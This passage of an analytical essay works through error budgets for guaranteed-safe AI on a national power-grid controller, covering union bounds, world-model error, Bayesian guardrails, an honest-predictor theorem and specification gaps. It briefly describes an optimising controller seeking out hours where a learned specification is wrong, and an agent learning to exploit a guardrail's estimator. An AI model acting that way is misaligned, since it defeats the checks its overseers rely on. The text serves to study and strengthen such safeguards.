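Subtracting these overlaps never removes too much, because a year with any errors is still counted at least once. A year with k errors adds k to the count, and since the links form no loop, at most k − 1 of them join errors that occurred in that year. The tree with the largest total overlap gives the lowest bound. Underestimating the overlaps is safe, but overestimating them could push the result below the true probability.

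The method works well when a model supplies the overlaps. Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, used it to estimate the probability that a robot hits an obstacle at some point on its route. They treated a collision at each time step as a separate event. A robot inside an obstacle at one step is likely to be there at the next, so the plain sum counts the same collision repeatedly. Over 100 simulated routes, the plain sum had a mean error of 41% relative to estimates from 100,000 random runs per route, compared with 9% for Hunter's bound. Linking each step only to the next gave an error of 10% and took less than a tenth of the time.

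A verifier could do the same for the grid's in-model risk. If it bounds p by adding up 8,760 hourly probabilities of a violation, a violation lasting three hours counts three times. If it also subtracts the probability of a violation in both hours of each consecutive pair, that violation counts only once.

No model supplies the overlaps between the budget's five terms. To subtract 10^-5 from the sum for the overlap between world-model error and deployment shift, someone would have to show that the two occur together in *at least* one year in 100,000. Safety evidence rarely establishes a minimum like this, because engineers collect it to show that errors are rare.

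The best possible bound is easy to compute for five events. Each event either occurs in a given year or doesn't, which gives only 32 combinations, and a computer can solve the resulting linear program almost instantly. An efficient method for large numbers of events is unlikely, because Kaski and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard when the inputs are the probabilities of single events and pairs.

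If every pair of events is independent, the probability of each overlap is the product of the two events' probabilities. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020) proved in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* that Hunter's bound is the best possible in this case, and that the plain sum (capped at 1) is never more than 4/3 of it. For five events of 0.15, the bound is 0.66 instead of 0.75. Full independence would give 0.556, which is lower because events that are independent in pairs can still be dependent in groups of three or more. For five events of 2 × 10^-5, assuming pairwise independence lowers the total of 10^-4 by 1.6 × 10^-9.

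### A care robot with three safeguards

It is easy to subtract too much. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents based on language models need three separately certified layers of protection. Its example is a robot a caregiver sends to check on care home residents. A user layer checks the robot's plan against the request and the home's rules, an operational layer checks that the robot is certified for its current surroundings, and a functional layer prevents collisions and excessive force. The paper assumes, for illustration, that the layers work with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92.

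The three failure probabilities are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08, which add up to 0.23. The probability that all three layers work is therefore at least 0.77, regardless of how their failures depend on one another.

For their second bound, Bensalem and colleagues assume that each pair of layers fails together with a probability of 0.02. They add all three overlaps back to the floor and present the result, 0.830, as another lower bound on safety. But it can't be a lower bound, because their own exact calculation, in which all three layers fail together with a probability of 0.004, gives 0.826.

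The mistake is subtracting every pairwise overlap. A run in which all three layers fail is counted three times in the sum of failures and subtracted three times, once for each pair, so it drops out of the total. The result is therefore a *lower* limit on the probability of failure, one of the Bonferroni inequalities that Kaski and colleagues state. The probability of failure is at least 0.17, so the probability of safety is at most 0.83. Hunter's bound subtracts only two of the three overlaps, which gives an upper limit of 0.19 on the probability of failure, so the correct lower limit on safety is 0.81.

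The error grows as failures overlap more. If each pair of layers failed together with a probability of 0.05, the second bound would be 0.92, even though the operational layer alone works only 90% of the time. Bensalem and colleagues warn that the figure can look reassuring as shared failures become more common, but still describe it as valid.

They prefer to certify the product of each layer's success probability given that the earlier layers worked: 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. This formula is also exact, so it should agree with 0.826, but the inputs contradict each other. If the operational layer works 94% of the time when the user layer works, the two must fail together with probability 0.043, not 0.02. The numbers are only illustrative, but estimates from separate tests of real layers could conflict in the same way. The plain sum avoids this problem because it doesn't use information about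 overlaps.

### Why a shielding method keeps the union bound

Scarbro and Mangal discuss this trade-off in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026). A shield is a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. Theirs is for agents with unreliable perception, such as an aircraft using a camera to follow a runway's centre line. An interval POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a model in which the agent can't see its true state and the probability of each observation is known only to lie within an interval.

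The aircraft model has 16 states and 16 possible observations, which makes 256 observation probabilities. Scarbro and Mangal estimate such probabilities from labelled data, with a confidence interval for each, and their guarantee requires every interval to contain the true value. By the union bound, we can be 95% confident that all 256 intervals do so if each has at most a 0.0195% chance of missing the true value.

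They keep the union bound because it holds under any dependence, though they admit that it is conservative here. All the intervals for one state come from the same sample, so the more often the camera gives one reading, the less often it can give the others. Replacing the sum with a product would require independence and would gain almost nothing, since each interval's allowance would rise only to 0.0200%. They also suggest building one joint confidence region for many probabilities, using known structure such as the probabilities for each state adding up to 1. This is more promising because it relies on a fact about the problem rather than an assumption about the errors.

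Much more of the pessimism comes from how the guarantee treats individual actions. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable with at least a chosen probability β, and in the paper's benchmarks the guaranteed probability of staying safe for H steps is β^H. One benchmark requires an agent to balance a pole for 15 steps. Even at 0.95, the strictest threshold tested, the formula gives only 0.46. The shield with the formal guarantee was too slow to run on this benchmark, but the shields that could be run kept the pole up in about 97–99% of simulated runs at their best settings. The formula assumes that every action only just meets the threshold, and it counts every unacceptable action as a failure even if it turns out to be harmless. As with the grid, the largest source of pessimism is counting possible errors as harm.

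### When the sum is too low

The total from the union bound can be below the true risk if a term is missing, or if somebody enters an estimate where the inequality needs an upper limit.

The sum would omit a source of error if someone applied Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee, which covers finite models, to a physical pole-balancing system. A real pole moves continuously, but their model divides position, velocity, angle and angular velocity into three ranges each, which gives 81 states plus one for failure. They point out that a guarantee for the continuous system would also need a bound on the error from this simplification, which they leave to other work.

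The care robot's floor of 0.770 has a similar limit, because it applies only to the probability that all three layers meet their guarantees. A floor on the probability that nobody is harmed would need another term for specification gaps, such as a missing rule to withhold water from a resident who could choke on it. On the grid, the most likely reason for leaving out a term is that nobody has a defensible number for it, but leaving it out amounts to setting it to zero.

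An estimate used in place of an upper bound is harder to spot than a missing term, because the list of terms looks complete. Suppose engineers simulate the grid for 50,000 years and see one violation. The estimate is 2 × 10^-5 per year, exactly the share allotted to in-model risk. But the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 9.5 × 10^-5, nearly the whole harm bound, before adding the remaining 5% of doubt. With no violations, the estimate would be zero, but the upper limit would still be 6 × 10^-5.

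Scarbro and Mangal measured how this substitution can affect an agent's behaviour by comparing their interval shield with one that treated the best estimate of each observation probability as exact. With each shield at its lowest-failure setting, the aircraft failed in 35.5% of simulated runs with the estimates and 25.5% with the intervals. On a grid-shaped obstacle course, the rates were 16% and 6%. But the interval shield more often blocked every available action and left the agent stuck. On the obstacle course, this happened in 80% of runs, compared with 52% with the estimates.

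The union bound is conservative, but its slack can be too small to absorb even a small omission. For five independent events, each with probability 2 × 10^-5, the slack is only 4 × 10^-9. Overestimating individual terms adds more slack, but often not enough. Suppose four of the terms are ten times too high, with true values of 2 × 10^-6. Together they add 7.2 × 10^-5 of slack. If the fifth term, for the world model, is set at 2 × 10^-5 but the evidence supports only 99% confidence in that model, the term is too low by almost 10^-2, more than a hundred times the slack.

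An engineer cannot show that the slack of 7.2 × 10^-5 covers a missing term unless they have an upper limit on that term. With that limit, they could include the term in the sum like any other.

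## World-model error

Modellers can look for an upper limit on the world-model term in three ways, and the term means something different in each. They can widen the model until they are almost certain that it contains the real grid, measure the distance between the model and the grid, or keep many candidate models and use data to decide among them.

### Widening the model

A sound over-approximation allows everything the real grid can do. Dalrymple and colleagues define the condition for a single step. Each state of the real system translates into a state in the model's simpler vocabulary, and whatever the real system does next must translate into something the model allows next from that state. If this holds at every step, each possible year on the real grid has a counterpart in the model, so no error builds up over the 8,760 hours. The share for world-model error is then the probability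 that the containment claim ("the model allows the true dynamics") is false, counted once for the whole year.

A more cautious world model gives a larger p. Suppose the controller keeps 5 GW in reserve for evenings when demand departs from the forecast. To be safe, the modellers allow departures of up to 6 GW on any evening and attach no probabilities to them. The verifier must then assume the worst case, a 6 GW departure that the reserve can't cover. It therefore certifies p = 1, which is a worthless guarantee even though the model is sound.

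One remedy is to buy another gigawatt of reserve, so that departures within the limit can't cause a violation. The wider model then costs money but adds nothing to p. The other remedy is to put a probability back into the model by allowing every pattern of demand in which a departure above 5 GW has a probability of at most q on any evening, whatever happened on earlier evenings. By the union bound, these departures add at most 365q to p, so a p of 2 × 10^-5 requires q to be below 5.5 × 10^-8. Ten years of records without such a departure support only q ≤ 8 × 10^-4 at 95% confidence, which would make p about 0.3.

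The modellers can't defend a small q, and a large q makes p too high. The sum of p and the doubt about containment is lowest at some q in between, but even that minimum may exceed the two shares' combined 4 × 10^-5.

How much doubt remains about a world model depends on how it is justified. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 (no model) to Level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. At Level 5 the containment claim can't be false, so world-model error needs no share of the error budget. A specification about the controller's own outputs, such as never ordering a plant above its rated power, could qualify, but one about blackouts couldn't. Level 4 models have been formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws. Level 3 models are causal models that human experts have fully audited, and Level 1 models are trained black-box simulators.

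Parts of the same world model can reach different levels. The flow of power through a line follows well-understood equations, so that part of the grid model might reach Level 4. The part that predicts evening demand won't, because demand depends on what millions of people decide to do. The grid guarantee needs both parts, so almost all the doubt about containment will come from demand.

### Dickson's objection and Ammann's reply

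Some critics think the whole approach fails at the world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) responds to several of them, including Andrew Dickson, who objects that any guarantee will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified that its onboard software was free of certain bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing or about what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson adds that a proof about the physical world would also need detailed data on its initial conditions, which are rarely available.

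Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. A model made of such claims doesn't need complete initial conditions, because it only has to bound what can happen next. For example, predicting the course of an infection would take an impossible amount of computation, but showing that a virus can't infect people might not. It might be enough to check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and to reject the virus if any pair could let it in. That test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and the grid's larger p has the same drawback.

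This is a good reply to the charge of simplification. The grid model contains no kettles, but it doesn't need them if its limits on total demand are wide enough. No proof inside the model can establish that they are, because that depends on the country's actual kettles. Dickson's objection therefore still holds in a narrower form, as the probability that the containment claim is false.

One of Ammann's own examples shows how easily that probability is left out. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann notes that it had no certified error bound. The robot's wins are evidence that the model is useful, but they provide little information about an error that matters once in 50,000 years.

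In a comment below the reply, another critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be feasible without being vacuous. That seems too strong for a power grid, which Ammann lists among the good candidates. The approach suits fields with a solid scientific basis, where the actions of individuals average out. These actions average out when people switch on lamps independently, but not on the evenings that matter for the bound, when a tariff or a football final makes millions of people do the same thing at the same minute.

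Hatfield-Dodds, who favours monitoring a system during use, also argued that it would be pointless for anyone who believed the guarantee. Monitoring is still useful under an error budget, which already allows for the model being wrong. Ammann proposes a monitor that compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious controller when they disagree. Such a monitor works well for hard limits, since a single 4 GW departure refutes a model that allows only 3 GW. Small probabilities are much harder to check this way, because ten years of evenings would not provide enough data to tell a q of 10^-8 from a q of 10^-6.

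### Errors that build up hour by hour

Many world models, including most that machine learning produces, give a single probability distribution for what happens next rather than a set of possibilities. That distribution is almost certainly not exactly the true one, so the budget uses its distance from the true distribution in place of the probability that the model is wrong.

Suppose that in every hour, whatever has happened so far and whatever the controller does, the model's distribution for the next state is within total variation distance ε of the true one. Imagine running the model and the real grid side by side from the same starting state, with the same controller. If two distributions are within ε of each other, it is possible to link their random draws so that the outcomes differ with probability at most ε. So in the first hour the two runs stay identical with probability at least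 1 − ε. If they are still identical, the same argument applies to the next hour. After n hours:

P(the two runs have been identical throughout) ≥ (1 − ε)^n

A violation on the real grid is either a violation in the model too, or it happens in a year when the runs have separated. Therefore:

P(violation on the real grid) ≤ p + 1 − (1 − ε)^n ≤ p + nε

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of result the simulation lemma. If two models are close at every step, any policy performs almost equally well in both, and the performance gap grows with the number of steps. Here, "performance" means whether a violation occurs during the year.

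For the grid, n is 8,760. An hourly distance of one in a million adds about 0.0087 to the risk over a year, which is 87 times the whole harm bound. To stay within a share of 2 × 10^-5, ε must be below about 2.3 × 10^-9.

The growth can reflect real risk, not just a cautious proof. If the model omits a fault that occurs with probability 10^-6 in each hour and always causes a violation, the true risk for the year rises by 0.0087.

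Dalrymple and colleagues use the same expression, (1 − ε)^n, in a footnote, but their ε is the probability that the model is wrong at a given step, not a distance. Their formula requires ε to bound the probability of a new error *given that the model has been right so far*. If ε bounds only the overall probability of an error in each hour, the safe lower bound is 1 − nε, which is slightly smaller. With ε = 10^-6, the two differ by about 4 × 10^-5, which is negligible in most applications but twice the share for world-model error here.

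The footnote's formula can also be far too pessimistic, since it charges a lasting doubt about the demand model 8,760 times instead of once.

### Differences that don't matter

Total variation distance counts every difference between model and reality, including harmless ones. Suppose hourly demand is normally distributed around its forecast with a standard deviation of 1 GW, and the model's forecast is 10 MW too low on average. No grid engineer would worry about this error, but it produces a distance of 0.004 per hour. Multiplying by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 35, which is useless as a bound. This overstates the distance, but even the exact figure for a year of independent hours is very large, at 0.36.

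To stay within the 2 × 10^-5 share of the error budget, the average forecast for the whole country would have to be accurate to within six watts. The exact calculation would allow an error of about 540 watts, a fraction of the power one kettle uses.

Approximate simulation relations, which Sofie Haesaert, Sadegh Soudjani and Alessandro Abate developed for verifying controllers, avoid this problem by allowing a tolerance. The two runs need only stay within, say, 0.3 GW of each other, except with probability ε in each hour. The verifier then checks the controller against a stricter specification that allows for a 0.3 GW error. If the in-model risk of violating the stricter specification is p′, the real risk of violating the original one is at most p′ + nε. The 10-megawatt mistake is within the tolerance, so it adds nothing to ε.

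The in-model risk is again larger, because p′ is at least p. The hourly probability must still be below 2.3 × 10^-9. If the gap between the two runs followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 GW, a tolerance of 0.3 GW would just be enough, since a gap of at least six standard deviations has a probability of about 2 × 10^-9. But nobody can check the shape of the curve that far out. Ten years of records contain 87,600 hours, so if gaps above 0.3 GW had a probability of 10^-6, the records would most likely contain none, and the term would be 0.0087 again.

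Supporting the required figure from data alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 1.3 billion hours (150,000 years) without a gap that large. Testing directly for an annual risk of 2 × 10^-5 would take just as long, so measuring the distance saves no time unless the modellers also know something about the structure of the error.

The limit on ε must also hold in every situation the controller steers the grid into, and an average over past data doesn't show this. A model that is perfect in 99.9% of situations and off by 0.5 in the rest has an average error of only 0.0005, but a controller that favours the remaining situations will encounter the error of 0.5. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of how learned models lead to unsafe decisions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. They conclude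 that predictive accuracy alone can't show that a system is safe.

Delgrange (2026) similarly argues in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that existing error estimates for learned world models are conservative and often assume that the data come from a fixed distribution or that the agent has already explored every state. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its data include no forklifts there. Delgrange proposes error certificates that the agent updates as it collects data. Until it has enough data on the shortcut, a verifier would mark the route as uncertified. This is a research agenda and not yet a method with numbers, but refusing to certify unfamiliar states is also sensible for a grid controller.

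Delgrange also describes safe policy improvement, an existing approach in which the agent keeps every world model that is plausible given the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. So far the approach works for small, finite problems with a lot of data.

### A Bayesian bound

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, also keep many models, called theories, but weight them by plausibility. They imagine a committee in which one unknown member holds the correct theory. A majority vote could overrule that member. Taking the most pessimistic forecast would always be safe, but one eccentric member could veto everything. They therefore use the most pessimistic forecast among members whose theories are still credible.

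Each theory starts with a prior probability, and Bayes' rule updates it as observations arrive. The result is the theory's posterior probability. The bound on harm follows in four steps, numbered here as in the paper:

- Proposition 4.2: with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, however long the data continue.
- Proposition 4.3: with the same probability, the true risk of harm is at most the largest value, over all theories, of (posterior × the theory's risk of harm) / (δ × the prior of the true theory).
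- Proposition 4.4: rank the theories by posterior, and keep each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all those above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, the true theory is always among those kept, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Proposition 4.5: under the same condition, the true risk is at most the highest risk that any of the kept theories predicts.

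Data generated by the true theory can lower that theory's posterior for a while, but the posterior's inverse never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare this inverse to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. If such a price had more than a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, investors could expect to profit by buying the share and selling it at that point. The true theory's posterior therefore has at most a δ chance of ever falling to δ times its starting value. This bound holds even when observations aren't independent, as on a power grid where today's demand depends on yesterday's.

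Here is a small case. Engineers have 100 theories of evening demand, each with a prior of 0.01. After some years of data, three are left with any noticeable posterior:

| Theory | Posterior | Risk of a death this year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 10^-6 |
| B | 0.049 | 10^-5 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.02 |

With δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Theory C has 0.001 of the total, so it is still included, and the bound from Proposition 4.5 is C's forecast of 0.02. Proposition 4.3 gives 0.04.

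A δ of 0.05 is far too large for the grid's budget. If δ gets the entire share of 2 × 10^-5, α must be below 2 × 10^-7, and Proposition 4.3 gives a value of 100, which cannot be a probability. Proposition 4.5 still gives 0.02, and this won't change until the data favour theory A over theory C by about five million to one.

The average of the three forecasts, weighted by posterior, is only 2.1 × 10^-5. Since the harm bound is a degree of belief, that average would be the right number for anyone whose real beliefs matched the prior, but engineers mostly choose priors for convenience. The pessimistic bound depends only slightly less on the prior, because α must be below δ times the prior of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory is true. This doesn't matter if all theories have equal priors. But if the prior favours simple theories and halves with every extra bit needed to write one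 down, a true theory that takes 100 bits more than the simplest could have a prior of about 10^-30. α would then have to be around 10^-35, and hardly any theory would ever drop out.

The bound's one advantage for a year-long budget is that it holds at all times simultaneously. If a guardrail blocks every action whose bound exceeds a threshold C in a given hour, the risk for the year is at most 8,760C + δ. The term 8,760C replaces the in-model risk, and δ becomes part of the world-model term.

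### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails of this kind in a small simulated game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions, each described by ten features that are either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features earn a reward, and each reward also includes random noise. If a reward exceeds a set threshold, an explosion ends the game, so seeking high rewards conflicts with staying safe. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all have the same prior probability. A game lasts at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

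The experiment compared four guardrails that block any action whose estimated risk of explosion exceeds a threshold C. One estimated the risk using the theories kept under Proposition 4.5, one used the posterior average, and one used the true theory, which would be unknown in practice. The fourth used an earlier proposition in the paper, which assumes independent data and therefore didn't strictly apply.

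The cheating guardrail allowed almost no explosions when C was small. At C = 0.1, explosions were common even with perfect knowledge, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives about a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The average also avoided explosions at small C, but at larger values it allowed many and generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

The results for Proposition 4.5 depended heavily on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked nearly everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail blocked little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as the average, sometimes slightly better or worse. The guardrail based on the independence assumption was about as cautious as the one with a low α.

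Each theory's prior is 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005, and once α exceeds 1/1,024 the proposition guarantees nothing. In practice, the bound overestimated the risk much more often than the guarantee requires, but mostly for fairly safe actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the bound usually underestimated the risk when α was large. A guardrail can therefore look well calibrated overall and still fail on the actions it is meant to block.

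### What δ leaves out

The experiment was designed so that the true theory was one of the 1,024 candidates and a computer could calculate every posterior exactly. Both conditions are in doubt on the grid, and δ does not account for the failure of either.

If the true theory isn't among the candidates, its prior is zero, no α is small enough, and the propositions no longer apply. More data doesn't necessarily help. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a coin is fair, but the only two candidate theories are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. As the tosses continue, the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

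They point out that, for independent data, belief will at least concentrate on the candidates closest to the truth. This is more reassuring for forecasting than for safety, because the closest candidates are those that predict most of the data well. The demand theory that best predicts 3,600 ordinary evenings may still be badly wrong about the 50 coldest ones.

This condition is the same as the containment claim. The list of theories is an over-approximation that the engineers hope is wide enough and then narrow with data. The Bayesian method lets a wide model worsen p less than treating all possibilities alike would, but it doesn't reduce the doubt about whether the original list was wide enough.

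The second condition concerns computation. Nobody can calculate exact posteriors over rich theories of a national grid, so a neural network would have to estimate them. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding which theories to keep is much harder than estimating the posterior. A theory with a posterior of 10^-6 can determine the whole bound, and an approximate search can easily miss it. Bengio and colleagues also list preventing the agent from learning to exploit the estimator's mistakes as an open problem.

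The world-model term on this route is therefore the sum of three terms: δ; the probability that the true theory is missing from the list or has a lower prior than the engineers assumed; and the probability that the approximation drops a theory it should have kept. The engineers choose δ, but there is no formula for the other two.

### The honest predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with some of the same authors, proposes training a neural network as the estimator, to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. The training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers, which is meant to leave it no incentive to distort them. A guardrail withholds any answer that would raise the predicted probability of a specified harm too much compared with giving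 no answer.

The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail for the whole deployment would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a limit called A_safe. The researchers sort all possible predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal posterior. The theorem is then:

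P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band. If C_bad is finite, a condition called "no large enrichment", a few lines of algebra prove that the fraction after training is at most R_shell times C_bad. If R_shell were 10^-9, a C_bad of 10,000 would give a useful bound of 10^-5, but a C_bad of a billion would also satisfy the condition and give a bound of 1.

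| Quantity or assumption | Does it have a number? |
|---|---|
| A_safe, the permitted rise in log-odds | Yes, but the designer chooses it |
| R_shell, the fraction of dangerous predictors before training | No. The paper says nobody can compute it directly |
| C_bad, the enrichment during training | No. The same applies |
| Accuracy: with enough training the predictor approaches the ideal posterior on the questions people ask, and understands them as intended | No. The claim is about the limit and gives no rate |
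| Guardrail adequacy: even the ideal posterior, used behind the guardrail for the whole deployment, stays within A_safe | No. Someone must check or assume it for each deployment |

The guardrail's adequacy is a separate assumption because many answers that each pass the guardrail could add up to a large risk, as small hourly errors do on the grid.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that R_shell should be tiny because serious harm needs many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^-20000. They call the number illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

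Without independence, the same inputs allow any fraction up to 1%, because one flaw could produce all 10,000 errors. Neural networks often fail this way, since misunderstanding one concept affects every question that involves it. Tests could show that a small claimed R_shell is too low by finding many dangerous predictors in a band, but failing to find them would not certify the value.

Even with numbers for both factors, the theorem would cover only part of the grid's world-model term. It defines danger relative to the ideal posterior rather than the real grid, and the 2026 paper explicitly excludes harm from honest mistakes due to too little data or computation. If ten mild winters have led every well-supported theory to underestimate the risk on cold evenings, even a perfectly honest predictor will give too low a risk, and the guardrail will let the controller act on it.

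## Specification gaps

The power cut that killed the man on the ventilator was within the specification's four-hour limit, so a perfect world model would not have saved him. The share of the error budget for deaths of this kind is 2 × 10^-5 per year, or one year in 50,000.

### Why the gap has no frequency

Engineers can estimate the risk from the ventilator problem once they know about it. Suppose the controller disconnects some district for three hours about once in ten years, eight people in a typical district depend on a ventilator at home, and each has a 1% chance of dying in such a cut. The chance of a death is then about 0.008 per year, 400 times the share. The engineers would shorten the limit or protect those households rather than accept that risk, so it would no longer need a place in the budget. The term then covers only harms that nobody has thought of, and engineers can't make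 this calculation for those.

Estimating a frequency also requires a population to count over. Storms recur, but a given specification either omits a harm or doesn't, and rerunning the same year wouldn't change that. Other specifications are a poor sample because different people wrote them for different systems, and nobody knows how many have gaps that have not yet caused a death.

There is also nothing to check the specification against. Modellers can compare a demand forecast with metered demand, but nobody has written down the full standard that the specification is supposed to meet, and a precise statement of that standard would itself be the specification. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls validating specifications the central bottleneck for AI-written software, because only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

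Operating records do show how often people die while the rules hold. If thirty grids had each run for twenty years under these rules without such a death, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate would be 0.5% per year, 250 times the share. Those grids were also run by human operators, who may have spared a district with a hospital even when no rule required it, which an AI controller would not do.

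### Omitted, wrongly formalised and disputed harms

The ventilator death is an omitted harm. No rule, in English or in mathematics, mentions people who need electricity to breathe.

A harm is wrongly formalised when the engineers thought of it but wrote a formula that doesn't express what they meant. Suppose they want no household to lose power for more than four hours in total in a night, but the formula limits each *interruption* to four hours. The controller can then cut off a district for four hours, reconnect it for one, and cut it off for another four. This would satisfy the specification, even though eight hours without power on a freezing night could kill someone.

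The mistake can be much smaller than that. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examines mathematical problems written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. If an engineer defined the reserve as supply minus demand in whole megawatts and required it never to be negative, the rule would hold even during a total blackout, because any shortfall would be computed as 0.

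Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on about 10,000 problems from five widely used collections and their variants, and found 4,833 possible defects. The computer could certify 398 of these as faults, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that nothing can satisfy the conditions. They warn against reading the counts as error rates, since some collections are copies of others. They also separate missing content from mistranslation, because fixing missing content means adding a condition, while fixing a mistranslation means correcting one.

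Disputes over what counts as harm have to be settled by a decision, not by repairing the specification. Suppose a woman with heart disease dies nine days after a permitted power cut left her without heating. Doctors could disagree about whether the cut killed her, and Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate because of such cases. The specification-gap term is larger if the regulator counts deaths within a month than if it counts only those within a day, and more data about the grid would not show which cutoff is right.

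Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA treats the choice of specification as a question for the people affected. It calls for research on how groups with different attitudes to risk can deliberate over specifications, and on bargaining methods for combining their preferences. For a harm bound, these groups would have to agree on a definition of harm before certification, because after a death the operator and the family would each have a reason to prefer a different definition.

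### Forbidding more than the harm

One way to shrink the gap is to write a specification that is sufficient for safety but not necessary. For example, the engineers can forbid any state in which a district has no power, instead of describing every way a power cut can kill. The ventilator death then violates the specification, as does every other death in a disconnected district, including those nobody imagined.

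The stricter specification raises the in-model risk p to about 0.1, because the three-hour cut that happens once in ten years was permitted before and is now a violation. The operator has to buy more reserve or improve the controller to bring p back down. The change is still worthwhile because it moves risk from a term that nobody can calculate to one that a verifier can bound.

The method gives the probability of entering the forbidden region, which measures the risk of harm only if nobody can be harmed outside that region. Suppose the voltage dips briefly but stays above the permitted minimum, and an old switch in a hospital fails to restore power to an operating theatre. A patient dies, although no district loses power and no limit is broken. The engineers could forbid smaller dips, but only if they suspected that these were dangerous.

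The running example allows an even stricter rule. Since it counts only deaths that present control-room practice would have prevented, the specification could forbid any loss of supply, however brief, that the control room would have avoided. This rule requires no list of victims, and it would cover the hospital if the model recorded dips that short. But it requires a model of what the control room would have done, and a mistake in that model is a world-model error. The engineers would replace one unproved term with another, though the new one is easier to test against records.

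### Several candidate specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a probability distribution over specifications when nobody is sure which one is right. Suppose the engineers give a weight of 90% to the four-hour limit, 9% to a one-hour limit and 1% to a ban on cutting off any district. A three-hour cut would violate the last two. If a controller has a 10% chance per year of making such a cut, the average probability of a violation is at least 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per year, a hundred times the whole harm bound.

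This figure would fall within the share only if the two stricter candidates had a combined weight below 1 in 5,000. Few engineers could be that confident in the four-hour limit, so in practice the controller has to satisfy the stricter rules too. The distribution gives a single number, but its weights are degrees of belief. It also assumes that the right specification is among the candidates, much as the Bayesian bound on harm assumes that the true theory is on the list, and none of these three candidates mentions hospital switches.

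The engineers could instead learn the specification from data, such as decades of control-room decisions. Reward learning uses people's choices to infer a function that scores outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data don't determine this function uniquely, even in unlimited amounts. If operators have never had to choose between a three-hour cut for one district and twenty-minute cuts for nine, their records fit specifications that rank either option higher. The learned function also depends heavily on assumptions about how choices reflect what people want, and people usually can't check it by reading it.

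Learning provides a measured rate of agreement between the specification and the operators' judgments. If operators judge 10,000 simulated hours and the learned specification agrees with them every time, the upper limit on disagreement, at 95% confidence, is 3 × 10^-4 per hour, or 2.6 hours in a year. This limit holds only for hours drawn in the same way as the test hours. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, under which a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop tracking it once a system optimises for the measure. A controller that gains by finding unusual hours will find the ones where the learned specification is wrong.

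### What an audit can show

As AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications, so human audits of them become more important. Ammann's thesis calls for tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Lahiri similarly describes the problem shifting from the difficulty of verification to a lack of specifications to verify against. Easier proofs also help with auditing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ. For the grid, a computer could search the world model for a year in which the four-hour rule holds and the one-hour rule fails, and a person could then judge whether anything terrible happened in that year.

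For *M2F* (2026), a system that translates mathematical literature into Lean, a human expert compared every theorem used as a proof target in its textbook tests with the original text and found nothing to correct. The researchers did not accept AI reviewers as a guarantee, because such reviewers can share blind spots with the AI that wrote the statements. An audit that finds no defects can be turned into a probability only if one also knows how many defects the auditor would have caught.

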